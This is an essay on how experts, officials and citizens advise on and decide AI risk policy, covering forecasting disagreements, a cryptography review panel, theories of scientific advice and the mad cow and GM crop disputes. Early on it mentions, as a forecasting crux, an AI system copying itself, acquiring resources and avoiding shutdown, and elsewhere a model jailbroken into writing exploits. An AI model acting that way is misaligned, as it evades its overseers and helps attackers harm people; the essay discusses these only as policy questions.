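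Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because of outside events. These three said that politicians and the public had begun to notice AI risk after GPT-4 was released. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

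The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

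An example from Rosenberg and colleagues helps explain why the effect is so small. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1 per cent and the chance of some alarming discovery at 20 per cent. Her estimate would rise to about 3.4 per cent if the discovery happened and fall to about 0.4 per cent if it did not. Even the higher estimate, more than triple her original one, would be far below the worried group's.

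These figures come from 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly, and they depend on the participants' predictions of how they would respond to evidence. Someone who sees an AI system copy itself and resist shutdown may change her mind more than she predicted. So the 5 per cent figure shows that neither side expected the best available tests to bring them together, but evidence might still do so.

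The two groups' views were closer than their headline figures. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. The groups differed over when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group reasoned from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

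### The institute's results in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, a project described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that the two groups now largely agree about how fast AI will progress. Assuming that AI will outperform about 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2100, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by about twice as much as experts over the previous nine months. Evidence seems to change forecasts when it keeps arriving and both sides accept that it is relevant.

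Estimates of catastrophe still vary enormously, partly because researchers ask about different events.

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried group, 2023 | The same | 20% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, without extra precautions | 21.5% |
| The institute's experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% |
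| The institute's experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 2% |

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the institute's 2026 figures and contrasts them with an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within decades. In the Delphi study, a loss of just over $100 billion could count as catastrophic, while the 2023 project required extinction or a near-permanent collapse. Comparing 21.5 per cent with 0.12 per cent would therefore exaggerate the disagreement. But different definitions can't explain the gap between 0.12 and 20 per cent, because both groups in 2023 answered the same question.

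People who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely may still expect serious harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters both think a major harmful event caused by AI is more likely than not by 2050.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Disagreements about AI risk can be about facts that tests could settle, forecasts without base rates, world views, or values. One dispute often involves several of these, and an advisory body can respond differently to each.

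A test could settle whether a weaker model can write the same exploit code as Fable 5. An advisory body can get experts on both sides to agree on the test and on what would count as passing it before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the losing side can say it was the wrong test.

Forecasters can estimate losses from cybercrime partly from a base rate, meaning how often similar losses have happened before, but they have no past cases of AI causing human extinction. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that such estimates are not produced by any validated method. It adds that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument about normative legitimacy is a good reason not to restrict a model merely because a panel put the risk at 10 per cent.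 But leaving a dangerous model unrestricted also exposes people to harm because of a belief that others reasonably reject, that the risk is small. An advisory body can publish the range of estimates and the reasons for them, state that no tested method produced them, and track the accuracy of related short-term forecasts.

People with differing world views can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, as the two groups did in 2023. An advisory body can ask each side to say in advance what would change its mind and by how much. It can also check whether the disagreement affects the decision. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25 per cent chance. If a missed danger would be 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off formula from the previous section, *C* / (*C* + *L*), makes a precaution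 worthwhile at any probability above about 0.01 per cent. Both groups' estimates are above that, so both should support the precaution. If a missed danger would be only 100 times as bad, the cut-off is about 1 per cent, and the groups should disagree. Advisers could therefore look for precautions with small downsides that both sides would accept, and spend less time trying to agree on a probability.

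Experts who agree on every probability can still disagree about values, as Panels A and B did in the previous section. In such cases, an advisory body can offer conditional findings and leave the choice to others.

### A question that experts could answer quickly

Disagreements are much easier to settle when experts share a standard of proof, as a case from cryptography shows. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results that an unreleased Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. The results included a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematical problem behind two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 specialists, gave its view the same day. Anthropic had shared the results with several members two weeks earlier.

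According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack does not threaten the standards as currently used. It would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are already far from feasible. Even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The attack gains its advantage as a quantity called *n* grows, but the two standards keep *n* at 256 and increase a different quantity to become more secure.

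CIRG could answer quickly because cryptographers had agreed on most of what they needed to assess the attack before it existed. They measure an attack by the computation it requires and compare it with the best attack already known. The standards have fixed, public specifications, so everyone assesses the same thing. Other specialists can check the mathematics, and the number of operations an attack requires does not depend on how companies or criminals behave.

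Nobody has proved that ML-KEM is unbreakable, and CIRG expects researchers to improve the new attack. Cryptographers rely on a system when many capable people have tried and failed to break it, and they broadly accept this as good enough for now.

Most questions about AI risk have no such convention. Experts have no common unit for how dangerous a model is, and they don't agree on how many failed attempts to get dangerous help from it would show that it is safe. Test results depend on the testers' prompts, tools and effort. The harm depends on what attackers do with the model and how well others defend themselves. Developers may also replace the model before anyone finishes studying it. Narrow questions, such as whether a given jailbreak works on rival models, come closest to the cryptographic case.

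Even CIRG's advice went beyond mathematics. It urged standards bodies to approve more varied systems even if this made them somewhat less efficient, which is a judgment about how much efficiency to give up for protection against an uncertain threat. Its quick answer also did not prevent alarm. Rumours had spread for days before the release, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

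CIRG also had little formal claim to authority. The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'* noted that CIRG's website did not explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any official powers. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reported that several members had ties to the cryptocurrency industry. These concerns probably mattered less than they would for a panel on AI risk, because outsiders could check CIRG's calculations. When outsiders can't check a panel's work, they have to rely much more on who its members are and how they were chosen.

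### Who counts as an expert?

The Delphi study admitted people with at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. These criteria may not be neutral, because people who think the dangers are imaginary are probably less likely to make a career of studying them. Experts could also nominate themselves, and they rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. They also note that 79 per cent of their experts came from Europe or North America. In the 2023 project, the worried participants came through referrals from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common.

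Choosing people by their forecasting record avoids some of these problems, but a good record on world events may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly. But company leaders have a large stake in the answer, and predicting what AI can do is different from predicting how much harm it will cause, so their forecasting record doesn't make them the best judges of risk.

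The choice of members can determine an advisory body's estimate of AI risk. Suppose a body draws its members from the two groups of 2023, and each member gives their group's final median for the risk of existential catastrophe. The average is about 10 per cent if the groups are equally represented, about 5 per cent if three-quarters of the members are sceptics, and about 15 per cent if three-quarters are worried, even though the evidence is the same each time. An advisory body can reduce this problem by recruiting in several ways, publishing its criteria, and reporting each group's estimates separately. If readers saw only an average of 10 per cent, they could not tell whether all the members gave that estimate or none did.

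## Which parts of the decision belong to scientists, officials and citizens?

An advisory body can recruit widely and report each group's estimates separately without settling who should act on them. Somebody has to choose the questions, judge the evidence, decide how much risk is too much, and take responsibility for the result. Philosophers and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about who should do each of these jobs, and recent proposals for AI mostly rework their answers.

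### Habermas's three models

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) distinguished three ways science and politics can work together. *Habermas’ Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (Sager, 2007) dates the distinction to 1963. In a technocracy, experts in effect rule, because politicians just carry out what expert advice seems to require. Under decisionism, politicians choose the goals and experts find the means. Habermas favoured a pragmatic model, in which experts and politicians keep questioning each other and the public can follow and criticise the exchange.

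Habermas objects that technocracy treats goals as necessities and so removes them from debate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives the examples of economic growth, social stability and national security. Experts can advise on how to achieve security, but nobody asks what kind of security people want, or why. For instance, an official who says that national security requires withdrawing an AI model has skipped the question of how much security its users may lose if they rely on it to defend their networks.

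Decisionism looks more democratic, and it resembles the formal mandate of many advisory bodies, including the UN Panel. But Habermas thought it left too little room for argument about values, because it treats them as fixed preferences that politicians can only add up or choose between. People may change their minds about what they want when they discuss it with others.

*Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) adds that politicians can't sensibly fix their goals before they know the consequences of the means of achieving them. Suppose a government decides to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, and experts find that the cheapest route relies heavily on bioenergy. Growing that much biomass could raise food prices, and the change in land use could even increase emissions. The government may then want to add food security to its goals, or reconsider the 2°C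 target itself. Similarly, a government might decide that no public AI model should help hackers, then learn that any filter strict enough to ensure this would also block people who repair software. It might then settle for a less ambitious goal.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch want scientific advisers to work like cartographers. The advisers would map several policies and their side effects with help from the people affected, and leave the choice of policy to politics. Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that this is arduous. It would be even harder for AI, because advisers know much less about what each policy would do.

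Sager tested versions of Habermas's models by surveying the Swiss cantons about their alcohol abuse policies. Overall, cantons did best where administrators dominated and had close ties to scientists, which seems closer to technocracy than to Habermas's dialogue. But one survey about alcohol is weak evidence about AI. It also measured the quality of policies and services, which bears only on output legitimacy, while the case for dialogue rests more on input and throughput legitimacy.

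### The honest broker

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, offers individual advisers a similar ideal in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. In his example, as described in *American Scientist*, a visitor asks a local where to eat. A "pure scientist" describes a healthy diet, and a "science arbiter" answers the visitor's factual questions. An "issue advocate" steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant. An "honest broker" gives information about all the restaurants so that the visitor can choose according to their own tastes.

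Pielke objects to "stealth issue advocates", scientists who campaign for a policy while claiming only to report the science, but not to scientists who campaign openly. He adds in *Making sense of science in policy and politics* that brokers are sometimes unnecessary, because rival advocates already cover the choices. Brokers help most when politics is gridlocked or the subject is highly specialised, both of which are often true of AI, and they may invent options that nobody had considered.

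A broker can't list every possible AI policy the way a guide can list every restaurant in a town. A broker who offers a minister a recall, vetted access, a better filter or closer monitoring has left out making developers liable for attacks and banning the training of such models. Each omission narrows the choice, perhaps without the broker noticing. Pielke could reply that brokers need only widen the choice, and that they could ask opposing advocates to add missing options. That seems right, but then someone other than the broker has to judge whether the list is fair. Such judgments can differ sharply. Pielke accused the IPCC of stealth advocacy, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, while Edenhofer and Kowarsch think one of its working groups already practises their mapping to some extent.

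### Who draws the line?

Decisionists and, to a lesser degree, Pielke assume that people can tell where science ends and policy begins. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, argues that people negotiate this boundary and that power depends on where they draw it. Her main evidence, in *Judgment Under Siege* (2005), comes from American disputes over who should review the science behind regulation.

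In 1983 the National Research Council (NRC), which advises the US government, published an influential report that defined risk assessment as purely technical and separated it from risk management, which also considers economic and social factors. But the NRC's own background studies found that assessment requires value judgments too. Industry wanted a single expert body to do all the assessments. The NRC instead recommended leaving them with the separate regulatory agencies, each of which had its own mandate from Congress. That recommendation made sense largely because assessments involve value judgments, which the official definition left out.

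Twenty years later, the White House budget office proposed to supervise outside peer review of important regulatory science, covering an estimated 200 or more documents a year. Few people object to peer review itself, but the plan would also have moved control over the reviews from the agencies to the White House. About two-thirds of the 187 written comments criticised the plan, and the office then narrowed it but kept its central idea.

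The same can happen with AI. If a government classes whether a model gives attackers meaningful help as a technical question, evaluators will answer it, and if it classes this as a policy question, ministers will. Either choice gives someone power, so people have reason to ask who made that choice.

Jasanoff thinks the legitimacy of expert advice depends on three "bodies": the body of knowledge, the experts themselves, and the advisory body they work in. Countries tend to focus on one and neglect the others.

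| Country | What it mainly relies on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Sound, untainted science | Opponents keep accusing each other of corrupting the science |
| Britain | Experienced individuals with a record of public service | A small trusted circle misses something, as with mad cow disease |
| Germany | Committees that include every recognised viewpoint | The committee sees no need to hear from anyone outside it |

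An AI panel could fail in any of these ways. Even with excellent data and distinguished members, it could lack legitimacy, for example if the companies it assesses can veto its reports.

One objection to Jasanoff is that, if the boundary is only a convention, politicians may feel free to move it whenever they dislike a finding. But some conventions are better than others. The voting age is a convention, and there are good reasons not to set it at 5 or 50. Jasanoff's own answer is to treat experts as delegates who make judgments for the public, based on assumptions the public can review. This would make experts accountable to the public, but it doesn't settle which questions they should decide.

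### Pamuk's paradox

In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that advisory committees face a dilemma even when everyone acts in good faith. Governments expect advice to be both neutral, which means refraining from moral and political judgments, and useful, which means helping the government set and achieve its goals. Pamuk argues that advisers can become more useful only by giving up some neutrality, and more neutral only by becoming less useful.

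For example, a committee could tell a minister that a model solved 71 of 100 hacking exercises. That is fairly neutral, but few ministers would know what to do with it. If the committee says instead that the model is dangerous, the minister can act, but "dangerous" combines a description with a judgment that something is bad enough to worry about. Summaries raise the same problem, because advisers have to judge what matters to choose what to leave out.

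Scientific advisers can settle a decision by what they leave out of a report. Suppose a committee omits a disaster because the evidence for it is thin and its probability is only about 1 in 1,000. Someone who thinks the disaster would be 5,000 times as bad as the cost of preventing it should pay that cost, since the expected loss is five times as large. But that person can't make this argument if the report never mentions the disaster.

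Pamuk rejects three proposed solutions. Betz would have advisers hedge their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt, but this discards uncertain findings that may be very important. Douglas would have advisers weigh the consequences of error, preferably by the public's values. Pamuk thinks this works where society has already settled the trade-off, as it largely has for toxic pollution, but not for a new technology about which the public has no settled values. Mark Brown, another political theorist, would choose committee members to represent a range of social perspectives. But a small group of scientists can't represent a whole society, and the organisers can't tell which perspectives matter until they know the technology's implications, which is what they wanted the committee to find out.

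Conditional findings that leave the trade-off between errors to the minister can be both useful and neutral, so "paradox" may be too strong a word. But advisers can handle only a few of a report's value judgments this way. The dilemma is therefore mild for a single explicit trade-off but severe for a verdict that depends on many hidden ones.

She wants outsiders to help solve the problem, so she proposes that committees publish dissenting opinions, as the US Supreme Court does, to show what the majority assumed and what it rejected. In 1976, after a small outbreak of swine flu, the director of the Centers for Disease Control polled his advisers by telephone and got them to agree to vaccinate the whole country. The government vaccinated 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. Several advisers later said they had thought a pandemic unlikely. Policymakers had not heard this from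 them, but would have learned it from a written dissent.

Politicians might abuse dissents by picking whichever opinion suits them. Pamuk admits that hardly any evidence exists on this, because committees rarely publish dissents. She cites experiments in which reporting uncertainty, especially as numbers, did not reduce people's trust in the findings. But the participants read about uncertain facts rather than disagreement among experts, so the experiments support her only indirectly.

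Some AI researchers put more weight on agreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) urges the field's best-known conference to build a consensus process based on the lessons of the IPCC, though it doesn't expect researchers to agree on everything. Dissents could still cover whatever the consensus leaves out, and they could also guide research. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) suggests that expert disagreement about a category of risk can prompt governments to speed up the search for evidence. A dissenter could state which evidence would change her mind.

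### A science court for AI

Pamuk also wants ordinary citizens to judge between experts. She adapts the "science court", which, according to Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?*, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in 1967. In his version, opposing scientists would argue only about the facts, and scientists from other fields would judge. President Ford set up a task force to consider the idea, but it faded after Jimmy Carter won the 1976 election. In *Page 99 Test* (2022), Pamuk calls the original elitist and technocratic. In her version, a citizen jury replaces the judges and considers facts and values together.

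Issues in Science and Technology's *Judging the Science* describes how it would work:

1. Members of the public petition for a hearing on a policy question.
2. The petitioners argue for one side, with some public money to recruit experts, and the court's staff recruit experts for the other.
3. The experts question one another in front of a jury chosen by lot.
4. The jury recommends a policy, which the government may reject.

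Suppose petitioners ask whether only vetted users should have access to AI models that can write working exploits for software flaws. An expert who testified that such models give attackers "meaningful help" would have to specify a baseline, and the other side could ask whether older models give the same help. Jurors would also hear how long defenders need to repair a flaw and how many defenders would fail the vetting. They could then weigh how much the restriction would slow attacks against how much it would slow defence. This process has an advantage over decisionism because it doesn't require anyone to separate the facts from the values first.

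But a science court would have been little use in the Fable 5 affair. Officials acted too quickly for anyone to choose a jury. The most useful evidence may be the exploit code, and publishing it would help attackers. Jurors could examine it in private, but then the public would lose the open argument that is one of the court's main benefits. The jury also might never have considered a better filter if it had been limited to two options, as in the version Pamuk describes in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022).

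Giving each side a team can also make a lopsided question look evenly balanced. A court on Anthropic's cryptography results would have had to find someone to argue that the attack threatened current standards, although CIRG had concluded that it did not. Pamuk replies that an open dispute also shows people what scientists don't dispute, and that the rules would keep out cranks. But whoever decides who is a crank would have much of the power she wants to give the jury.

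She agrees that jurors would need some scientific literacy, though not a doctorate, and cites research on trial juries that handled complex cases well. A science court seems best suited to setting a standing rule, such as how much help beyond existing tools a model may give attackers before its developer must limit access. Jurors could take months to set the rule, and officials could then apply it quickly when a case arose.

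### Who may question the technical work?

In the early 1990s, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz described post-normal science, in which the people affected by a decision help review the science behind it. *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, by Amodio, applies this framework to the EU's governance of AI and says it is meant for cases where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high, and decisions urgent". Ordinary peer review works well for routine problems, but in these cases Funtowicz and Ravetz want an "extended peer community" that includes people with a stake in the outcome as well as specialists. People with a stake can say whether the assessors asked the right question, and they often know things that specialists don't. A hospital's network manager, for instance, knows how long the hospital actually takes to install a software update.

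The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans worried that this approach left open how far participation should extend. In a 2002 article, *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, they accepted that technical decisions had lacked legitimacy when only certified scientists took part. They proposed including people with relevant expertise, whether or not they have qualifications. After fallout from Chernobyl reached the hills of Cumbria, for example, sheep farmers there understood local grazing better than the government's scientists did. Collins and Evans would count the farmers as experts on that subject, but not citizens who merely lived nearby. They would open the political phase of a decision to everyone and limit the technical phase to experts in this broader sense.

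In practice the two positions overlap considerably. Both would admit the farmers to the technical assessment, along with a self-taught hacker who is good at getting around a model's safeguards. They differ over someone like a pensioner who knows nothing about software but might lose her savings in an AI-assisted attack. Funtowicz and Ravetz would let her question the assessment, while Collins and Evans would let her help decide only what to do about it.

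Collins and Evans are surely right that having a stake in a decision gives a citizen no insight into whether a piece of exploit code works. But what they call the technical phase also includes decisions to which that stake is relevant, such as whether a model's partial answer to a dangerous request counts as a failure. It is probably better to let affected people challenge the value judgments in an assessment but not vote on its measurements. Someone would have to identify those judgments, and the experts who made them may be badly placed to do so.

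In a later book, Collins and Evans proposed a committee of specialists, whom they call "owls", to report impartially how strong the scientific consensus is. Politicians could still overrule the consensus but not misrepresent it. Pamuk objects that the owls would have to decide how much evidence is enough and what to leave out of a summary, so their report would contain value judgments. That is true, but the owls would still make it harder for a minister to invent a consensus.

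### Is trusting a citizens' panel any better than trusting experts?

A further objection to citizens' panels is that nearly everyone affected by a decision will not be on the panel. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that citizens govern themselves only if they can come to see the laws they must obey as reasonable. If a panel makes the decision, she argues, everyone else has to defer to it blindly, because they have no control over its members and have not gone through the deliberation that persuaded the panel.

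Deliberation changes people's minds, which weakens an argument that defenders of mini-publics often make, that the members are people like us and so their conclusion is what we would think if we had the time. Suppose 60 of a panel's 100 members oppose restricting an AI model at the start and 30 oppose it at the end, and nobody moves the other way. An opponent who stayed at home knows that the panel began with people like her, but she can't tell whether she would have been among the 30 who changed their minds or the 30 who didn't. The majority's verdict alone therefore gives her little reason to think that she would agree with it.

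Another reply is that citizens defer to parliaments and scientists all the time. Lafont answers that deference isn't blind when people keep some control, as voters do when they can remove their representatives. Voters can't remove a citizens' panel that has already disbanded. The distinction seems fair for parliaments, but it counts against scientific advisers about as much as against citizens' panels, since voters can't remove the advisers either.

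The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren have a better answer. They argue that people can reasonably use a mini-public as a source of trusted information, much as they might use a consumer magazine, if its members had no vested interest and heard all sides. On this view, the verdict is evidence that people may weigh against other evidence, and it doesn't bind anyone. Lafont also accepts such uses. She thinks mini-publics can challenge majority opinion or start a debate on a subject that most people have not yet considered, as is the case with many questions about AI.

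Lafont's objection is much stronger against giving a panel the final say than against asking its advice. A government that restricts a model "because the panel said so" gives opponents no reasons to assess. If it publishes the panel's reasons, votes and dissents, opponents can check whether their view was raised and how others answered it. But Lafont's standard is hard to meet for every rule about AI, because the public can't debate hundreds of technical requirements. For the obscure ones, the realistic alternative to a panel's judgment may be that of a few officials under little public scrutiny.

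### Three ways to divide the work

Some designs try to specify what scientists, officials and citizens should each do. The NRC's 1996 report *Understanding Risk* proposed replacing the NRC's 1983 distinction between assessing and managing risk with a repeating cycle of analysis and deliberation. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue 2026) divides the tasks of AI governance between assemblies and specialists. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier 2026) proposes a council of citizens to choose AI constitutions, the documents that set out the values and rules developers use to train their models.

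| Design | Citizens | Experts | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Help frame the questions and interpret the answers | Carry out the analysis | Run the process and decide |
| Xiyue | State values, limit emergency powers in advance, review conduct afterwards | Diagnose incidents | Respond to emergencies within the limits |
| Frazier | Choose three constitutions | Suggest constitutions and analyse the candidates | Make federal contracts depend on adopting one of the three |

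In the NRC's cycle, officials, specialists and affected people first discuss what they need to know. Specialists analyse it, and everyone then discusses what the results mean, which may lead to more analysis. In an AI assessment, participants might ask evaluators to test for fraud as well as cyberattacks. If they then learn that the failure rate depends on whether partial answers count, they can ask for both figures and debate which one matters. The NRC divides the decision by job, and this division can work even when the technical work involves value judgments, because people get repeated chances to notice them. The cycle takes time and has no natural end, so officials have to decide when to stop. Well-funded groups can also afford to attend more of the meetings.

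Xiyue divides tasks by whether they suit slow deliberation. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging later whether institutions acted properly. They should not diagnose a technical incident, because they are slow, they usually lack the specialised knowledge, and giving them the details could be dangerous. In a case like Fable 5, an assembly might have decided beforehand that officials could suspend a model for a week on credible evidence of a serious jailbreak, but must then either publish their reasons or lift the order.

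This division of roles is hardest to maintain when someone must decide whether a jailbreak is "serious". Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about that, and in Xiyue's scheme the specialists who diagnose the incident would settle it. If they are very cautious, they will trigger the emergency powers far more often than the assembly intended. Asking them to put their values aside may not help. According to *On Elephants and Octopuses*, Stephen John argues that researchers find it hard to separate out the value judgments built into their methods. The assembly could limit the problem by defining a serious jailbreak and the standard of proof in advance. Its later review would have to cover the diagnosis as well as the officials' response, with independent specialists to explain the confidential parts.

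Frazier's council would consist of 100 randomly chosen Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose from constitutions submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would analyse the proposals and evaluate how models trained on them behave. Companies could ignore the chosen constitutions, but those that did would lose access to federal contracts.

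Formally, the citizens choose the values and CAISI supplies the facts. But CAISI's analysis is also supposed to ensure that no candidate constitution poses "undue risks", and deciding which risks are undue requires a value judgment. If CAISI can remove candidates on that ground, it will make part of the choice before the council meets. CAISI would probably also help compile and vet the council's training materials. The companies have influence too, because the council may select constitutions but not draft them, and few groups besides the companies have experience writing them.

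Any constitution also needs interpretation. An article in Lawfare proposes that AI companies set up internal courts to interpret ambiguous rules for their models and build up precedents. If companies did this with the council's constitutions, the companies' courts would decide much of what the citizens' words meant in practice. The council could keep more control if it heard appeals on the most disputed rulings, and if CAISI had to publish its objections to a candidate and let the members overrule them.

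## What did disputes over mad cow disease, GM crops, climate and Covid-19 show?

Frazier's council and Pamuk's science court are only proposals, but governments have already tried most parts of such designs, including small expert committees, open consultations, panels chosen by lot and large international assessments, in older disputes about risk. Five of these disputes left unusually full records of how people reached a judgment and whether others accepted it.

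### Mad cow disease: half of a finding

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. The dispute was over whether people could catch it by eating beef. An MP later recalled in Parliament that ministers knew of some civil servants' worries about this by February 1988 but did not tell the public (Hansard, 2001).

In 1988 the government asked four scientists, led by the zoologist Richard Southwood, for advice on BSE. None of them specialised in this family of brain diseases, and they had almost no direct evidence. They reasoned mainly from scrapie, a similar sheep disease that people had been exposed to for two centuries without apparent harm. In February 1989 they concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

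Ministers needed both halves of that finding because, by the cut-off formula, a small chance of danger doesn't justify doing little if missing the danger would be disastrous. But over the next few years ministers and officials kept repeating that the chance was small and mostly left out how serious a mistake would be. In May 1990 vets reported that a cat had died of a similar disease. This weakened the argument from scrapie, because it suggested that the new disease crossed between species more easily. Within days the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

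In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people after all. More than 170 people in Britain have since died of the human form of the disease.

A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips found in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote, and they feared that the public would overreact if they discussed it openly. Phillips described the aim of their communications as "sedation". The government had ordered slaughterhouses to keep the riskiest parts of cattle out of food, but it had not told the people carrying out and enforcing the rule that human lives might depend on it, and enforcement was often poor. Besides damaging trust, the secrecy therefore reduced output legitimacy as well as throughput legitimacy.

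Phillips concluded that governments earn trust by being open, including about uncertainty, and that advisory committees should publish their advice and their reasoning. According to Just Food, the new Food Standards Agency promised to do this, saying of uncertainty and risk that "we say so". One inquiry can't prove that candour would have kept the public's trust. People might have stopped buying beef in 1989 and blamed the government for that. But they would have known what they were accepting, and people have no good reason to accept a reassurance that leaves out what could happen if it is wrong.

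### GM crops: who turned up, and who didn't

A few years later, Britain tried a much more open approach to deciding whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. The government commissioned a science review by a panel of 26, an economic study and a public debate (GM Nation?). It was also awaiting the results of large field trials. The government pledged to take account of lay people's views as well as expert advice (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*).

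The main debate lasted six weeks in June and July 2003. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the debate's official evaluators, reports that about 20,000 people attended open meetings. Anyone could also fill in a feedback form, and 36,557 people did.

The organisers knew that people with strong views were the most likely to come, so as a check they recruited 77 other people into ten small groups. The groups met twice, two weeks apart, and their members kept diaries in between. The recruiters turned away anyone who had recently worked in biotechnology, journalism or a relevant campaign, and admitted farmers only if they said they had a completely open mind (Lezaun and Soneryd 2007, *Consulting citizens*).

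The two strands produced different results. Of respondents on the open forms, 54 per cent never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain and only 2 per cent would accept them in any circumstances, according to the extract from the official report in GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). The small groups favoured delay over a permanent ban and were more willing to see benefits, according to Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*.

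Just after the debate, the evaluators also asked a representative sample of 1,363 people the questions from the form. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36 per cent of them opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent neither supported nor opposed it. Comparing their answers with those on the open forms shows where self-selection affected the results.

| Statement | Agreed on open forms | Agreed in representative survey |
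|---|---|---|
| We don't know enough about long-term health effects | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers | 14% | 45% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |

The people who turned up reflected the public's caution fairly well but its view of the benefits very poorly. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, concluded that public opinion was fragmented, with much ambivalence alongside outright opposition. They recommend including a representative survey in any such exercise that aims to measure public attitudes. That seems right, and a survey costs little compared with 600 meetings.

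The evidence doesn't show that the small groups represented the public better than the open meetings did. Lezaun and Soneryd point out that the official report assumed that ordinary people rarely think about GM, then inferred that anyone who cared enough to attend an open meeting was not ordinary. By that reasoning, taking an interest in a subject disqualifies people from representing the public on it. The small groups also became more worried about the risks over their two weeks, and more convinced of some medical benefits. With 77 people and no control group, nobody can tell how much of that change came from deliberation and how much from newspaper coverage.

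In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that Britain would oppose growing the GM beet and oilseed rape from the trials, because the weedkillers used with them had left less food for wildlife (Hansard, 2004). It would accept one GM maize in principle, under conditions. An opposition MP asked what the point of the public debate had been if the government ignored it. Beckett replied that the commission which proposed the debate had never intended it as a referendum. She also argued that the new rules on monitoring and labelling gave people the caution they had asked for.

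This reply is partly right, since participants did ask for strict regulation. But Rowe and colleagues found no clear sign that the debate had influenced the policy, and the government could have announced much the same decision without it. The timing made influence difficult, because the trial results came out in October 2003, three months after the meetings ended, so people had argued about wildlife without the main evidence on it. The organisers got the budget doubled, to £500,000, but only after a struggle. Michael Meacher, the environment minister until 2003, told the Open University that the government hadn't wanted too many people to get involved. A committee of MPs called the debate an opportunity missed, according to UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004).

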